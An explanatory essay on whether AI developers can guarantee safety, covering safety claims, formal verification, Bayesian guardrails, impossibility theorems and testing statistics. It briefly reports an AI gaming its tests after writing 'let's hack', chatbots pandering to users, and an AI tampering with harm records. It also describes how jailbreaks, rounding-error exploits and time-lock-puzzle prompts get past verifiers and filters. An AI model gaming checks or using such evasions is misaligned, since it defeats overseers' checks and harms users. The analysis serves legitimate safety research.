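# Can AI developers guarantee safety, or only improve the odds?

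## What a safety claim says

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tell customers, governments and the public that their systems are safe. A safety claim is a statement that a named system, in a named setting, will not cause a named harm, or will do so only rarely. A company may base such a claim on a mathematical proof, tests, months of use without an accident or expert judgement. People who hear only the word "safe" cannot tell which of these the claim is based on, or how much the company has promised.

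ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that a society accepts in a given context. Some risk, which engineers call residual risk, always remains after designers have done their work. Cars can therefore be safe in this sense even though people will die in them. ISO/IEC say the general public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They advise drafters to avoid the word where they can and describe what the product does, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

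### The parts of a claim

The same advice suits AI. A claim that outsiders can check has roughly this form:

> When operator O runs system S in setting E over period T, the probability that S causes harm H is at most p. The claimant holds this with confidence c.

Most of these parts come from engineering practice. The final draft of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary standard, describes a claim as a true-or-false statement about the limits on a clearly defined property. A full claim also covers how long the limits apply, under what conditions, and how uncertain the claimant is that the property will stay within them. A claim about AI needs to name the operator, which is not on that list, because the company that trains a model is often not the company that runs it.

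For a chatbot that must not help anyone make a chemical weapon, S is the whole product, including any filter that screens its answers, so a company that changes the filter has a new system and needs a new claim. E covers who can reach the chatbot, in which languages, and whether it can search the web. H also needs a careful definition, because mentioning a toxic chemical and giving instructions that work are very different harms.

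The probability p means little without a unit, such as per request or per year. If each request independently has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing out usable instructions, the chance of at least one failure over n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 63% for a million requests. A service that handles ten million requests a day would have about ten failures a day on average. A low failure rate per request therefore doesn't mean that failures will be rare over a year.

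The company could fill in the template as a guarantee that no request will ever get weapons instructions out of this chatbot, as long as every answer passes through the filter and the filter recognises every such instruction. Here p is zero, and the only doubt is whether the assumptions hold. A mathematical proof can support such a claim only as far as they do, and showing that the filter recognises every weapons instruction is as hard as showing that the chatbot is safe.

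The company could instead report a measured rate. If hired testers make 10,000 attempts in May and 20 succeed, the observed rate is 0.2%, and the company can say with 95% confidence that the true rate for attempts of this kind is below 0.3%. That bound doesn't cover other kinds of attempts. Anthropic gave a real measured rate in 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on its public model Fable 5. Anthropic added a new layer of safeguards and said that the technique now failed about 99% of the time, according to Jacobs, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. That is a p of about one in a hundred for a single known technique. The figure has no stated period or confidence level, and it doesn't cover techniques that nobody had tried.

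The company could instead publish an estimate from a panel of chemists and security specialists, who might put the chance that someone will injure people within the next year using a weapon the chatbot helped to make at 1 in 500. That is also 0.2%, but it means something very different from the testers' 0.2%, which came from counting bad answers. The panel is judging the chance of an event that has never happened, based on what its members know about chemistry and about people who want such weapons. Its estimate is about the harm the public fears, which a count of bad answers can't measure directly, but outsiders have no tally to check it against.

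### Two meanings of "assurance"

ISO/IEC/IEEE define assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not show certain harmful behaviours, or will do so very rarely. As an example of "rarely", they give "no more than once in a million demands", where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act.

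In the template, assurance refers to c, and p can take almost any value. Bloomfield and Rushby speak of weak assurance for failure rates around one in a thousand, modest for one in a million and strong for one in a billion. They suggest one in a trillion where human survival is at stake, though they call all these allocations speculative. They welcome the recent work that has made AI more reliable, but they distinguish it from assurance, which requires a justified claim that failures will stay below some bound. A developer can cut a failure rate tenfold and still be unable to justify such a claim.

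Outside engineering, to assure someone is to promise. The two meanings came into conflict in California in 2024, over a bill on the largest AI models known as SB 1047. The version before an Assembly committee would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon. It said that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The bill therefore allowed some risk, and also some doubt about how large the risk was.

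Opponents publicly claimed that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that "every possible use" of a model was harmless. In the template's terms, they took p to be zero, c to be total and E to be the whole world. Researchers at Caltech called such confidence virtually impossible, which is true of the requirement as opponents described it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary critical of the bill's opponents, concludes that this misreading probably helped to get the bill's original wording removed. Legislators replaced it with "reasonable care", an older legal standard that Brookings thought would probably be less rigorous on safety but more legally certain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway.

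The critics could more fairly have complained that the definition described what reasonable assurance was not, and gave no figure for the risk or the confidence. Even a developer who read it correctly could not have known how much evidence was enough.

### Chance and ignorance

The numbers p and c measure different kinds of doubt. Statisticians call doubt that comes from randomness aleatoric and doubt that comes from lack of knowledge epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. She can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%. On another day she may estimate it at 20% but be quite unsure of that estimate because she has little data.

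Chatbots involve both kinds of uncertainty. Most choose their words partly at random, so one may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. More testing will not remove that variation; the developer would have to change the system. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) notes that additional data may improve the estimate of a probability while the variability itself remains. The developer also does not know whether some untried phrasing would get an answer every time. Such a phrasing either exists or does not, and a longer search helps to find out.

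Ignorance can easily outweigh chance. Suppose a developer is 99% confident that its chatbot fails at most once in a million requests. If the claim is wrong, which has a 1% chance, the true rate could be anything. The most that can be said about the next request is

P(failure) ≤ c × p + (1 − c) = 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 ≈ 0.01,

or about one in a hundred, ten thousand times the headline figure. This is a worst case, since it supposes that a wrong claim means failure on every request. For ordinary users that is absurd. For an attacker who has found the right phrasing it is not far off.

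Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that someone who must decide at once may not care where the uncertainty comes from. Developers are seldom quite in that position, because they can delay a release and keep investigating. Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) includes the distinction in its definition of safety, which involves reducing both the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected ones. Varshney notes that some decision theorists would combine everything into a single probability. The formula above can do that, but a developer who publishes only the result leaves out the information about whether more testing would help.

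### Why a language model is unlike a designed machine

The engineers of an aircraft control system list the hazards, write requirements that deal with them, turn the requirements into a specification and build to it. They then check each stage against the one before, and check that nothing extra in the software does harm. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, instead gets its behaviour from training. This adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well, across a huge body of writing mostly from the web, and further training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Bloomfield and Rushby describe such behaviour as developed experimentally and opaque to detailed understanding, whereas strong assurance has always depended on near-complete understanding of the system. Developers also can't easily write down what they want. In the Singapore Consensus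 on AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) point out that some biology protocols serve both harmless and harmful experiments, and that a user can split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. Training also rewards a stand-in for the goal. A chatbot that learns from users' approval can learn to pander to their opinions, and one AI system, after writing "let's hack", found programs that passed its tests without solving the problems. Several developers publish long specifications or "constitutions" for their models, but an instruction to choose the less harmful answer is much less precise than a specification that an engineer can check a system against.

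An autopilot reads a known set of instruments, whereas a chatbot accepts any text. People also put general-purpose models to many uses with different hazards, and Bloomfield and Rushby observe that any built-in protection has to work in all of them. Some users also try to make the system fail. An input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block is called a jailbreak, and Bengio and colleagues cite a large competition that produced over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems already in commercial use. They also report that developers have greatly increased the work an attacker must do, but this gain is hard to express as a single p. A failure rate averaged over ordinary requests is a poor guide to how a model handles someone who deliberately picks the worst request, so the setting E has to include how skilled the attackers are and how long they keep trying.

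### Partial control

Developers use safeguards such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring, and access limits. Few of these give full control, and "partial control" can mean two different kinds of shortfall.

Risk managers take it for granted that a control may not always work. ERA's *Control*, a glossary entry from the European Union's rail agency, quotes the international risk-management standard, under which a control is a measure that maintains or modifies risk and "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". ISO/IEC make the same point about machinery, where experience has shown that even well-designed guards can fail and that people get around them. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists safeguards an operator can use while a system is running, such as checking inputs for signs of attack, filtering answers and watching the model's written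 reasoning for harmful plans. The report calls these safeguards imperfect, especially against attacks designed to defeat them.

Control may also cover only some parts of a system or its use. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), on AI systems that operate a computer for their user, divides control among four groups. Developers shape the model. Deployment teams decide which tools and permissions it gets, and operators and users approve or stop its actions as it works. A fourth group maintains the registries and plug-ins that extend it. Each group can undo the others' work. For example, careful training may not be enough to make a deployment safe if the model has broad permissions. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no single actor can ensure that AI agents, meaning systems that act with little human oversight, are reliable and secure.

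If a filter misses some bad answers, the developer can improve it or add another. A better filter doesn't help if a customer's product doesn't use it, so the developer has to persuade the customer to install it or limit the safety claim to systems the developer runs. Both problems can occur together. If a filter stops 95% of weapons requests wherever it runs, and the products it runs on receive 60% of those requests, it stops 57% overall. That share falls once the people making the requests learn which products lack the filter.

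## What mathematical proofs can and cannot establish

A developer needs a mathematical proof to give a guarantee. Proofs about AI are possible in principle because a neural network is an exact calculation that multiplies, adds and compares numbers. Apart from rounding, the same inputs always give the same outputs. Proofs are difficult because a network has far too many possible inputs to check one by one, and because someone has to define mathematically what the network must not do.

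### The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a system that tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers first focused on a lookup table, which needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 small neural networks could do the same job in under 3 megabytes. Engineers had previously tested such systems in simulation, in one case with 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation can't rule out a bad answer between the points tested. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that the networks gave no bad answers within chosen ranges of inputs.

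Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. A separate network covers each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice: carry on ("clear of conflict"), or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 nodes in six hidden layers.

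A property of such a network is a statement that whenever the inputs fall within certain ranges, the outputs satisfy certain inequalities. One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested concerns an intruder coming almost straight at the drone:

"Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score if the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, is within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and has a heading of at least 3.10 radians relative to the drone's, and if the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more.

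The solver searches these ranges for an input that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If none exists, the property holds.

Most of the calculation is easy to reason about, because each node adds up weighted values from the layer before, and mathematicians have long had good methods for systems of such sums. The next step is harder, because a node with a negative total passes on zero instead, so every node is either on or off. A network with 300 nodes has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, and each is a separate problem, so no computer could go through them all.

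Reluplex adapts the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints. It starts from values that may be inconsistent, for example because a node receives one total and passes on another, and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only for nodes it has repaired five times. It also calculates limits on each node's value as it runs, which often determine whether the node is on or off.

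Limits on a node's total can make splitting it unnecessary. For example, suppose a network has one hidden node that computes max(0, x), another that computes max(0, −x), and an output equal to their sum. Someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 1. The first node's total is between 0 and 1, so the node outputs x. The second node's total is between −1 and 0, so the node outputs 0. The network's output is therefore x, which can't exceed 1, and the proof needs no splits. In the ACAS Xu runs, splitting about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle all the others.

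The team ran 171 checks, each of one property on one network. These produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and five checks ran out of time. The head-on property held for all 42 networks tested, which took just under eight hours of computing. One counterexample revealed a fault that simulations had also suggested, in which a network disagreed with the original table, and the team planned to retrain that network. The other 35 all violated a single property, which required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the fault in those cases was in the requirement, not the networks.

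### Rounding errors

The proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers store them with limited precision and round after each step. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have made their solver at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it passed one millionth. They say these precautions increase confidence but do not guarantee a correct result.

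Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker could exploit the gap, though they worked with image classifiers, not the ACAS Xu networks. They started from an image for which a verifier had certified that no small change to the pixels would alter the network's answer. They dimmed the image until the verifier could only just certify it, and dimming it by a further ten-millionth would have lost the certificate. They then used the verifier to find the altered image that came closest to changing the answer. For that image, the network's margin was smaller than the computer's rounding error, so tiny random changes were enough to produce a wrong answer that the verifier had certified as impossible.

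They found such images for every software implementation they tried, on both ordinary processors and graphics chips. Each implementation rounds differently, so each needed its own search. An attacker who can also choose the network has an easier task, and could submit one that passes verification but still misbehaves. Such a failure is very unlikely to happen by accident, because the inputs lie so close to the edge of what the verifier can certify. A proof meant to hold against attackers has to cover rounding too, either by allowing for the worst possible error or by applying to networks that compute in whole numbers. The setting E in the safety claim then includes the chip and the mathematical library that run the network.

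### How far the methods scale

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a yearly contest between tools that verify neural networks. ACAS Xu is now one of the easier benchmarks. Three of the thirteen tools settled all 186 of its checks within the limit of 116 seconds each. In 2017, proving one property took more than two and a half hours per network on average.

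An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The largest network in the contest, an image classifier, has 138 million, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of the properties set for it. But some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, and a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, involve more complicated operations. The contest's two image-recognising transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers each, and the checks on them allowed each pixel to change by no more than one part in 255. The winning tool proved 123 of 200 such checks, which were chosen to leave out the easy ones. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but that result needs some caution. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the contest, and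 the α,β-CROWN team, which designed these checks, had filtered out most of those that could have caught a false proof.

Work on language models is at a similar scale. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to bound how much a transformer's output can change when its input changes slightly. The largest artificial model it covers has 265,000 parameters, and certification takes about 54 seconds per input. The same method certified the answers of BERT-tiny, a very small pretrained language model, on 27 to 29 of 30 test sentences. Leading chatbots run on models with billions of parameters or more.

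Making a network easier to verify also reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list an image classifier, trained with verification in mind, that labelled 57% of ordinary test images correctly. A verifier could confirm for only 35% of the images that the label would stay the same under small changes to the pixels. The verifier ran out of time on just over 1% of the images, so most of the gap between the two figures is due to weakness in the network rather than limits of the verifier.

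The tools make mistakes. α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result among more than 3,000 checks, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they discover a false proof only if another tool produces a counterexample. Rounding can also make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. Since 2026, a counterexample overturns another tool's proof only if it breaks the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network on a fixed reference program. One that breaks the property only within a tolerance of one ten-thousandth earns points but doesn't overturn the proof. In the longer term, the organisers would like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

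Each of these properties is a comparison between numbers. "The chatbot never explains how to make a nerve agent" can't be written that way, because nobody has specified which strings of words count as an explanation. Researchers can't yet use formal methods to support strong claims about how the most capable models behave, and their developers don't commonly use them for this.

### Guaranteed safe AI

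Some researchers want to extend proof from small networks to powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces auditable evidence that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. In the template for a safety claim, the world model represents the setting E, the specification defines the harm H, and the verifier supplies the probability p.

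The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where its builders are unsure, should err towards predicting too many bad outcomes. The specification has to express how much risk society accepts, which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave to collective deliberation. The verifier has to be correct, but it can give an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as computing power grows, rather than prove that the probability is zero. The aim of proving that the probability of failure stays below a set threshold is commonly called "provable probabilistic safety".

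Proponents of mathematical safety proofs argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Proponents also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory, but it shows that theory can reduce risk, not that it can guarantee safety, since some bridges still collapse. Engineers also understand steel much better than anyone understands what people will do with a chatbot's answers.

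The approach already works on small problems. One set of problems in the verification contest concerns controllers for simple physical systems whose state can be described with two to six numbers. Each problem combines the controller, a description of how the system moves, and a requirement that the system stay safe if it starts out safe. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving the requirement in six cases and refuting it in the other six. Unlike the ACAS Xu proofs, these proofs cover the whole range of states that the problem allows.

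### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out a probabilistic guarantee for an AI that acts in a world it doesn't fully understand. They imagine a guardrail that checks each action as the AI proposes it and blocks the action if the probability of harm could be too high. The true probability is unknown, so the guardrail has to calculate an upper limit on it.

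Suppose there is a list of theories about how the world works, and one of them is true. Each theory assigns a probability to every possible observation and to any proposed action causing harm. Each also starts with a prior weight, based on how plausible it seems before any evidence. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. As a result, theories that predicted events well gain weight.

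The safest policy would be to use the highest estimate of harm from any theory on the list, since the true theory is on the list and its estimate can't be higher. But a long list will include absurd theories under which every action is disastrous, so the guardrail would block everything. It needs a way to drop implausible theories without dropping the true one.

1. The weight of the true theory seldom falls far. Bad luck can make the truth look unlikely for a while, but the reciprocal of its weight does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this reciprocal to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. The chance that such a price ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1 in 100, since otherwise a buyer could expect a profit by waiting for it. More generally, if P* is the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ its weight never falls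 below δ × P*.

2. Rank the theories by weight. Keep a theory only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The combined weight is never more than 1, so any theory with a weight of at least α stays on the shortlist. If α is smaller than δ × P*, step 1 means that the true theory stays on the shortlist at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ.

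3. Take the highest estimate of harm on the shortlist. While the true theory is there, the true probability of harm can't be higher:

P(harm, under the true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm) given by any theory on the shortlist.

The choice of α matters a great deal because it determines how readily the guardrail discards theories. Suppose three theories have equal prior weights. After some evidence, theory A has a weight of 0.90 and gives a 0.1% probability of harm from an action, theory B has a weight of 0.09 and gives 2%, and theory C has a weight of 0.01 and gives 30%. The ordinary Bayesian estimate is the weighted average, 0.57%, while the guardrail's estimate depends on which theories it keeps.

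| Cut-off α | Theories kept | Upper limit on harm | Limit holds with probability just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | A, B and C | 30% | 98.5% |
| 0.05 | A and B | 2% | 85% |
| 0.2 | A only | 0.1% | 40% |

A safety claim gives a limit on harm, p, and a level of confidence that the limit is right, c. Here a developer can change a setting to get a stricter limit with less confidence, or a looser one with more, without learning anything new.

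If the observations are independent draws from a source that never changes, the guardrail can use a simpler rule and pick the theory with the largest product of weight and harm estimate. With enough data, the true theory has the largest weight, so the chosen theory's harm estimate must be at least as high as the true theory's for its product to be as large. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed, and the independence assumption rarely holds for an AI that acts, because its actions change what it observes next.

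Both versions assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero. If it is missing, the inequality doesn't apply. In the independent case the weights still settle on whichever theories fit the data best, but a theory that fits well may be wrong about harm. The guardrail also has to calculate the weights exactly, or with a known margin of error. Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with neural networks, which have their own weaknesses. The open problems they list include how to stop the AI that proposes the actions from learning to find loopholes in the estimator, how to define harm, and how to search for cautious theories.

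One test of the idea used a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. There were 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start, and the true one was always among them. Over 10,000 rounds of up to 25 turns, a guardrail with α near zero blocked almost everything, so it prevented most explosions but earned little. With α near 1, it seldom blocked anything and the machine often exploded. By the formula in step 2, 90% confidence in this game requires an α below about 0.0001, which makes the guardrail overcautious. The theorem's guarantee therefore conflicted with the guardrail's usefulness, even in a game built to satisfy the theorem's main assumption.

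The experiment also included a guardrail that used the true theory. It too failed often when the limit on the probability of harm was 10% per turn, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns adds up to a 93% chance of an explosion.

### Where the unproved risk goes

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that the proof covers the part of the problem that was already manageable, while most of what could go wrong lies in the world model and the specification, which nobody proves correct. Even if the proof is perfect, with only 95% confidence in the world model and specification, the probability of harm could still be as high as 5%.

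The verification work gives this objection some support. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and a well-understood purpose, yet the experts still wrote a requirement that 35 networks broke for acceptable reasons. A requirement that was instead too weak to exclude some dangerous advice would have produced a proof and no warning. The 130 proofs also concern only the advice. Katz and colleagues mention as future work showing that a drone that follows the advice will avoid a collision, which needs a model of how both aircraft move. Another problem in the 2026 contest includes such a model, for a small four-rotor drone. To simplify the calculation, its designers replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to approximate them. Two tools settled all 80 checks, but their proofs apply only to the approximation.

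The gap is much wider for a chatbot. A world model would have to predict what a reader does with an answer, and a specification would have to distinguish a chemistry lesson from instructions for making a weapon. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that harm and causation are hard to formalise, and suggest using several specifications or a probability distribution over them. Bengio and colleagues take the same approach in their bound, treating each interpretation of "harm" as part of a theory. This helps with ambiguity as long as the right interpretation is among the candidates.

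They also identify a case in which evidence can't distinguish between two theories of harm. Under one theory, harm counts when it happens, and under the other, it counts when someone records it. The two make identical predictions as long as the records are accurate, so an AI that learns to tamper with the records could satisfy one theory while violating the other. A cautious guardrail keeps both on its shortlist until the first tampering and can block that tampering if the true theory counts it as harmful.

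Supporters of formal methods can reply that a proof can be useful without covering the whole world. Some parts of an AI system are small and have exact rules. A developer might prove that the program handling an AI agent's payments never sends more than $100 without a person's approval. The specification is one line long, and the world model is little more than the rules of the programming language. Researchers are working on such proofs for AI-written code, the software around a model, and the barriers that contain it. They are also working on ways to build larger systems from verified parts. AI may make this work easier. Vibecheck, a verification tool that its makers describe as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote much of the code from plain-language instructions, came second in the 2026 contest with no incorrect results.

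Proving that a filter works is harder. The contest includes two small networks that sort sentences, one of them for requests for medical advice, and its designers suggest that verified networks like these could screen what reaches a larger model. The best tools settled all 1,080 checks, and the networks failed 662. Each check covers a box of points in the numerical space used to represent sentences, so some failures may involve points that match no real sentence. A separate, unverified language model turns the sentences into numbers, so a proof about the small network leaves open whether the filter recognises every dangerous request, which was the key assumption in the chatbot's guarantee.

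The payment program also shows the limit of the reply. An agent that can't overspend can still buy the wrong thing or give bad advice. A proof about one component supports a guarantee only against the failures that component controls.

### What theorems rule out

Mathematics can also show that some guarantees are unattainable. Such theorems have premises too, and a developer may be able to avoid them.

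One theorem concerns training. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a harmless writer and a harmful one. The harmful writer has a share α of the mixture, and training makes α small. (This α has nothing to do with the guardrail's.) A prompt acts as evidence about which writer is at work, so Bayes' rule gives:

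odds of the harmful writer after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × (probability that the harmful writer would produce the prompt ÷ probability that the harmless one would)

If the two writers differ enough, an attacker can write a prompt in the harmful writer's style, and each sentence raises the odds that the model will continue as that writer. Suppose training has cut α, the harmful writer's starting probability, to one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is on average 1.65 times as likely to come from the harmful writer as from the other. The odds are even after about 28 sentences and 99 to 1 after about 37. If training cut α by another factor of a million, the attacker would need only about 28 more sentences.

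The theorem assumes that a model behaves like a mixture of two writers, one harmful and one harmless, who stay distinguishable as the text goes on. If prompts can be long enough, some prompt will bring out any behaviour that training makes rare without removing, and longer prompts do so more reliably. Real models may not divide so neatly. The theorem does not rule out a model with no harmful component, but complete removal is hard to show because a standard language model gives some probability to every possible next word. It also does not rule out limiting the length of prompts or using safeguards outside the model, such as filters.

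*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if time-lock puzzles exist, there are models for which no efficient filter on prompts can work. A time-lock puzzle is a message scrambled so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of calculation. An attacker can hide a harmful request in one. The model can do the calculation and answer the request. A filter with less computing power than the model, as a fast and inexpensive filter would have, can't do the calculation, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. The paper proves a similar result for filters on answers in some settings.

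Ball and colleagues prove that such models exist, but not that every chatbot is one. A filter with as much computing power as the model could open the puzzle too, but would be much more expensive to run. The model could also refuse the request after opening the puzzle, and they conclude that safety has to come partly from inside the model. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues applies to those internal safeguards. Together, the two results make it hard to see how trained refusals and a filter with much less computing power than the model could ever justify a p of zero for a powerful general-purpose chatbot. They don't show how small p can get, and both are consistent with a filter that stops every attack people actually try.

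Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, states that no method can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. Someone could then write a program that runs any other program in a sealed area, where it can't delete anything, and deletes a file once that program finishes. Running the checker on the combined program would show whether the other program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide that for all programs.

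The theorem matters for AI agents that write and run code, because it rules out a perfect checker for everything they might write. But it applies only to programs with no limit on time or memory, and to a checker that must always answer and never be wrong. A checker that blocks a program whenever it answers "don't know" can avoid every false approval, but will also reject some harmless code. Developers can also restrict agents to a simpler language or to fixed limits on time and memory. The theorem does not apply to a network such as ACAS Xu, which has a fixed size and a fixed set of inputs, because its calculation always ends.

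For such networks the obstacle is computing time. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying them is NP-complete by showing how to rewrite any 3-SAT problem, a standard kind of logic puzzle, as a question about a network. If NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, as most computer scientists believe, then every verifier will take too long on some networks. A stronger claim, that the worst cases must take exponentially long, depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Verification is still NP-complete, and whether a fast general solution exists is still an open question. The refutation also does not provide a fast verifier, because rewriting a question about a large network as a 3-SAT problem can make it far larger.

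The theorems of Rice and of Wolf and colleagues assume nothing about computing time, so the refutation doesn't affect them. The theorem about filters depends on secure time-lock puzzles. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't yet tell whether any particular puzzle is affected. A flaw in one design would not refute the theorem, because it requires only that some secure puzzle exists. If every such puzzle turned out to be breakable, this proof that filters must fail would no longer hold, but developers would still have to show that their own filters work.

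## How rare a failure testing can rule out

Developers can't prove that a chatbot will never explain how to make a nerve agent, so they test it and count the failures. Suppose a tester sends 3,000 requests for weapons instructions and the chatbot refuses them all. The result is encouraging, but a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests would probably not have shown up.

### The rule of three

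If the chatbot fails on each request with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n requests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | The failure rate could still be | Failures at that rate in 100 million uses |
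|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.1 |

To be 95% confident of less than one expected failure over some number of uses, a developer needs to run three times that many tests without a failure. For a service that handles ten million requests a day, making that claim for one year would take about 11 billion failure-free tests, or three years' worth of requests.

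Failures during testing raise the bound, to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two. A developer who fixes the fault has a new system and has to start counting again. Developers may also be tempted to keep fixing and rerunning until a run shows no failures. If a chatbot fails 0.1% of the time, twenty runs of 3,000 requests each would produce one run with no failures on average, whether twenty developers did one run each or one developer did all twenty.

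### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this limit long before chatbots existed. A common target for software that could bring down an airliner is at most one failure in a billion hours. The rule of three also applies to running time, so confirming that software meets the target takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running side by side would need more than three centuries. The same arithmetic limits what we can learn about a driverless car's safety from its mileage.

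In 1993 the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods can't establish the reliability such software needs. They also examined reliability growth models as a way around the problem. These models fit a curve to the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers fix bugs, then extend it into the future. Butler and Finelli found that the models don't remove the need for excessive testing.

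Developers can also have separate teams write separate versions of a program, so that the system fails only when the versions fail together. If each of two versions fails once in 30,000 uses, and they fail independently, both will fail together about once in 900 million uses. Testers can check each version's failure rate with 90,000 clean runs. But if both teams mishandle the same one use in a million, the system will fail about 900 times as often as calculated, and 90,000 runs would probably miss the problem. Testers would need millions of runs of the two versions together to detect it.

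Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, cited in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reached a similar conclusion in the same year. If engineers know nothing about a program except that it has run for some time without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run for as long again. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software, but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

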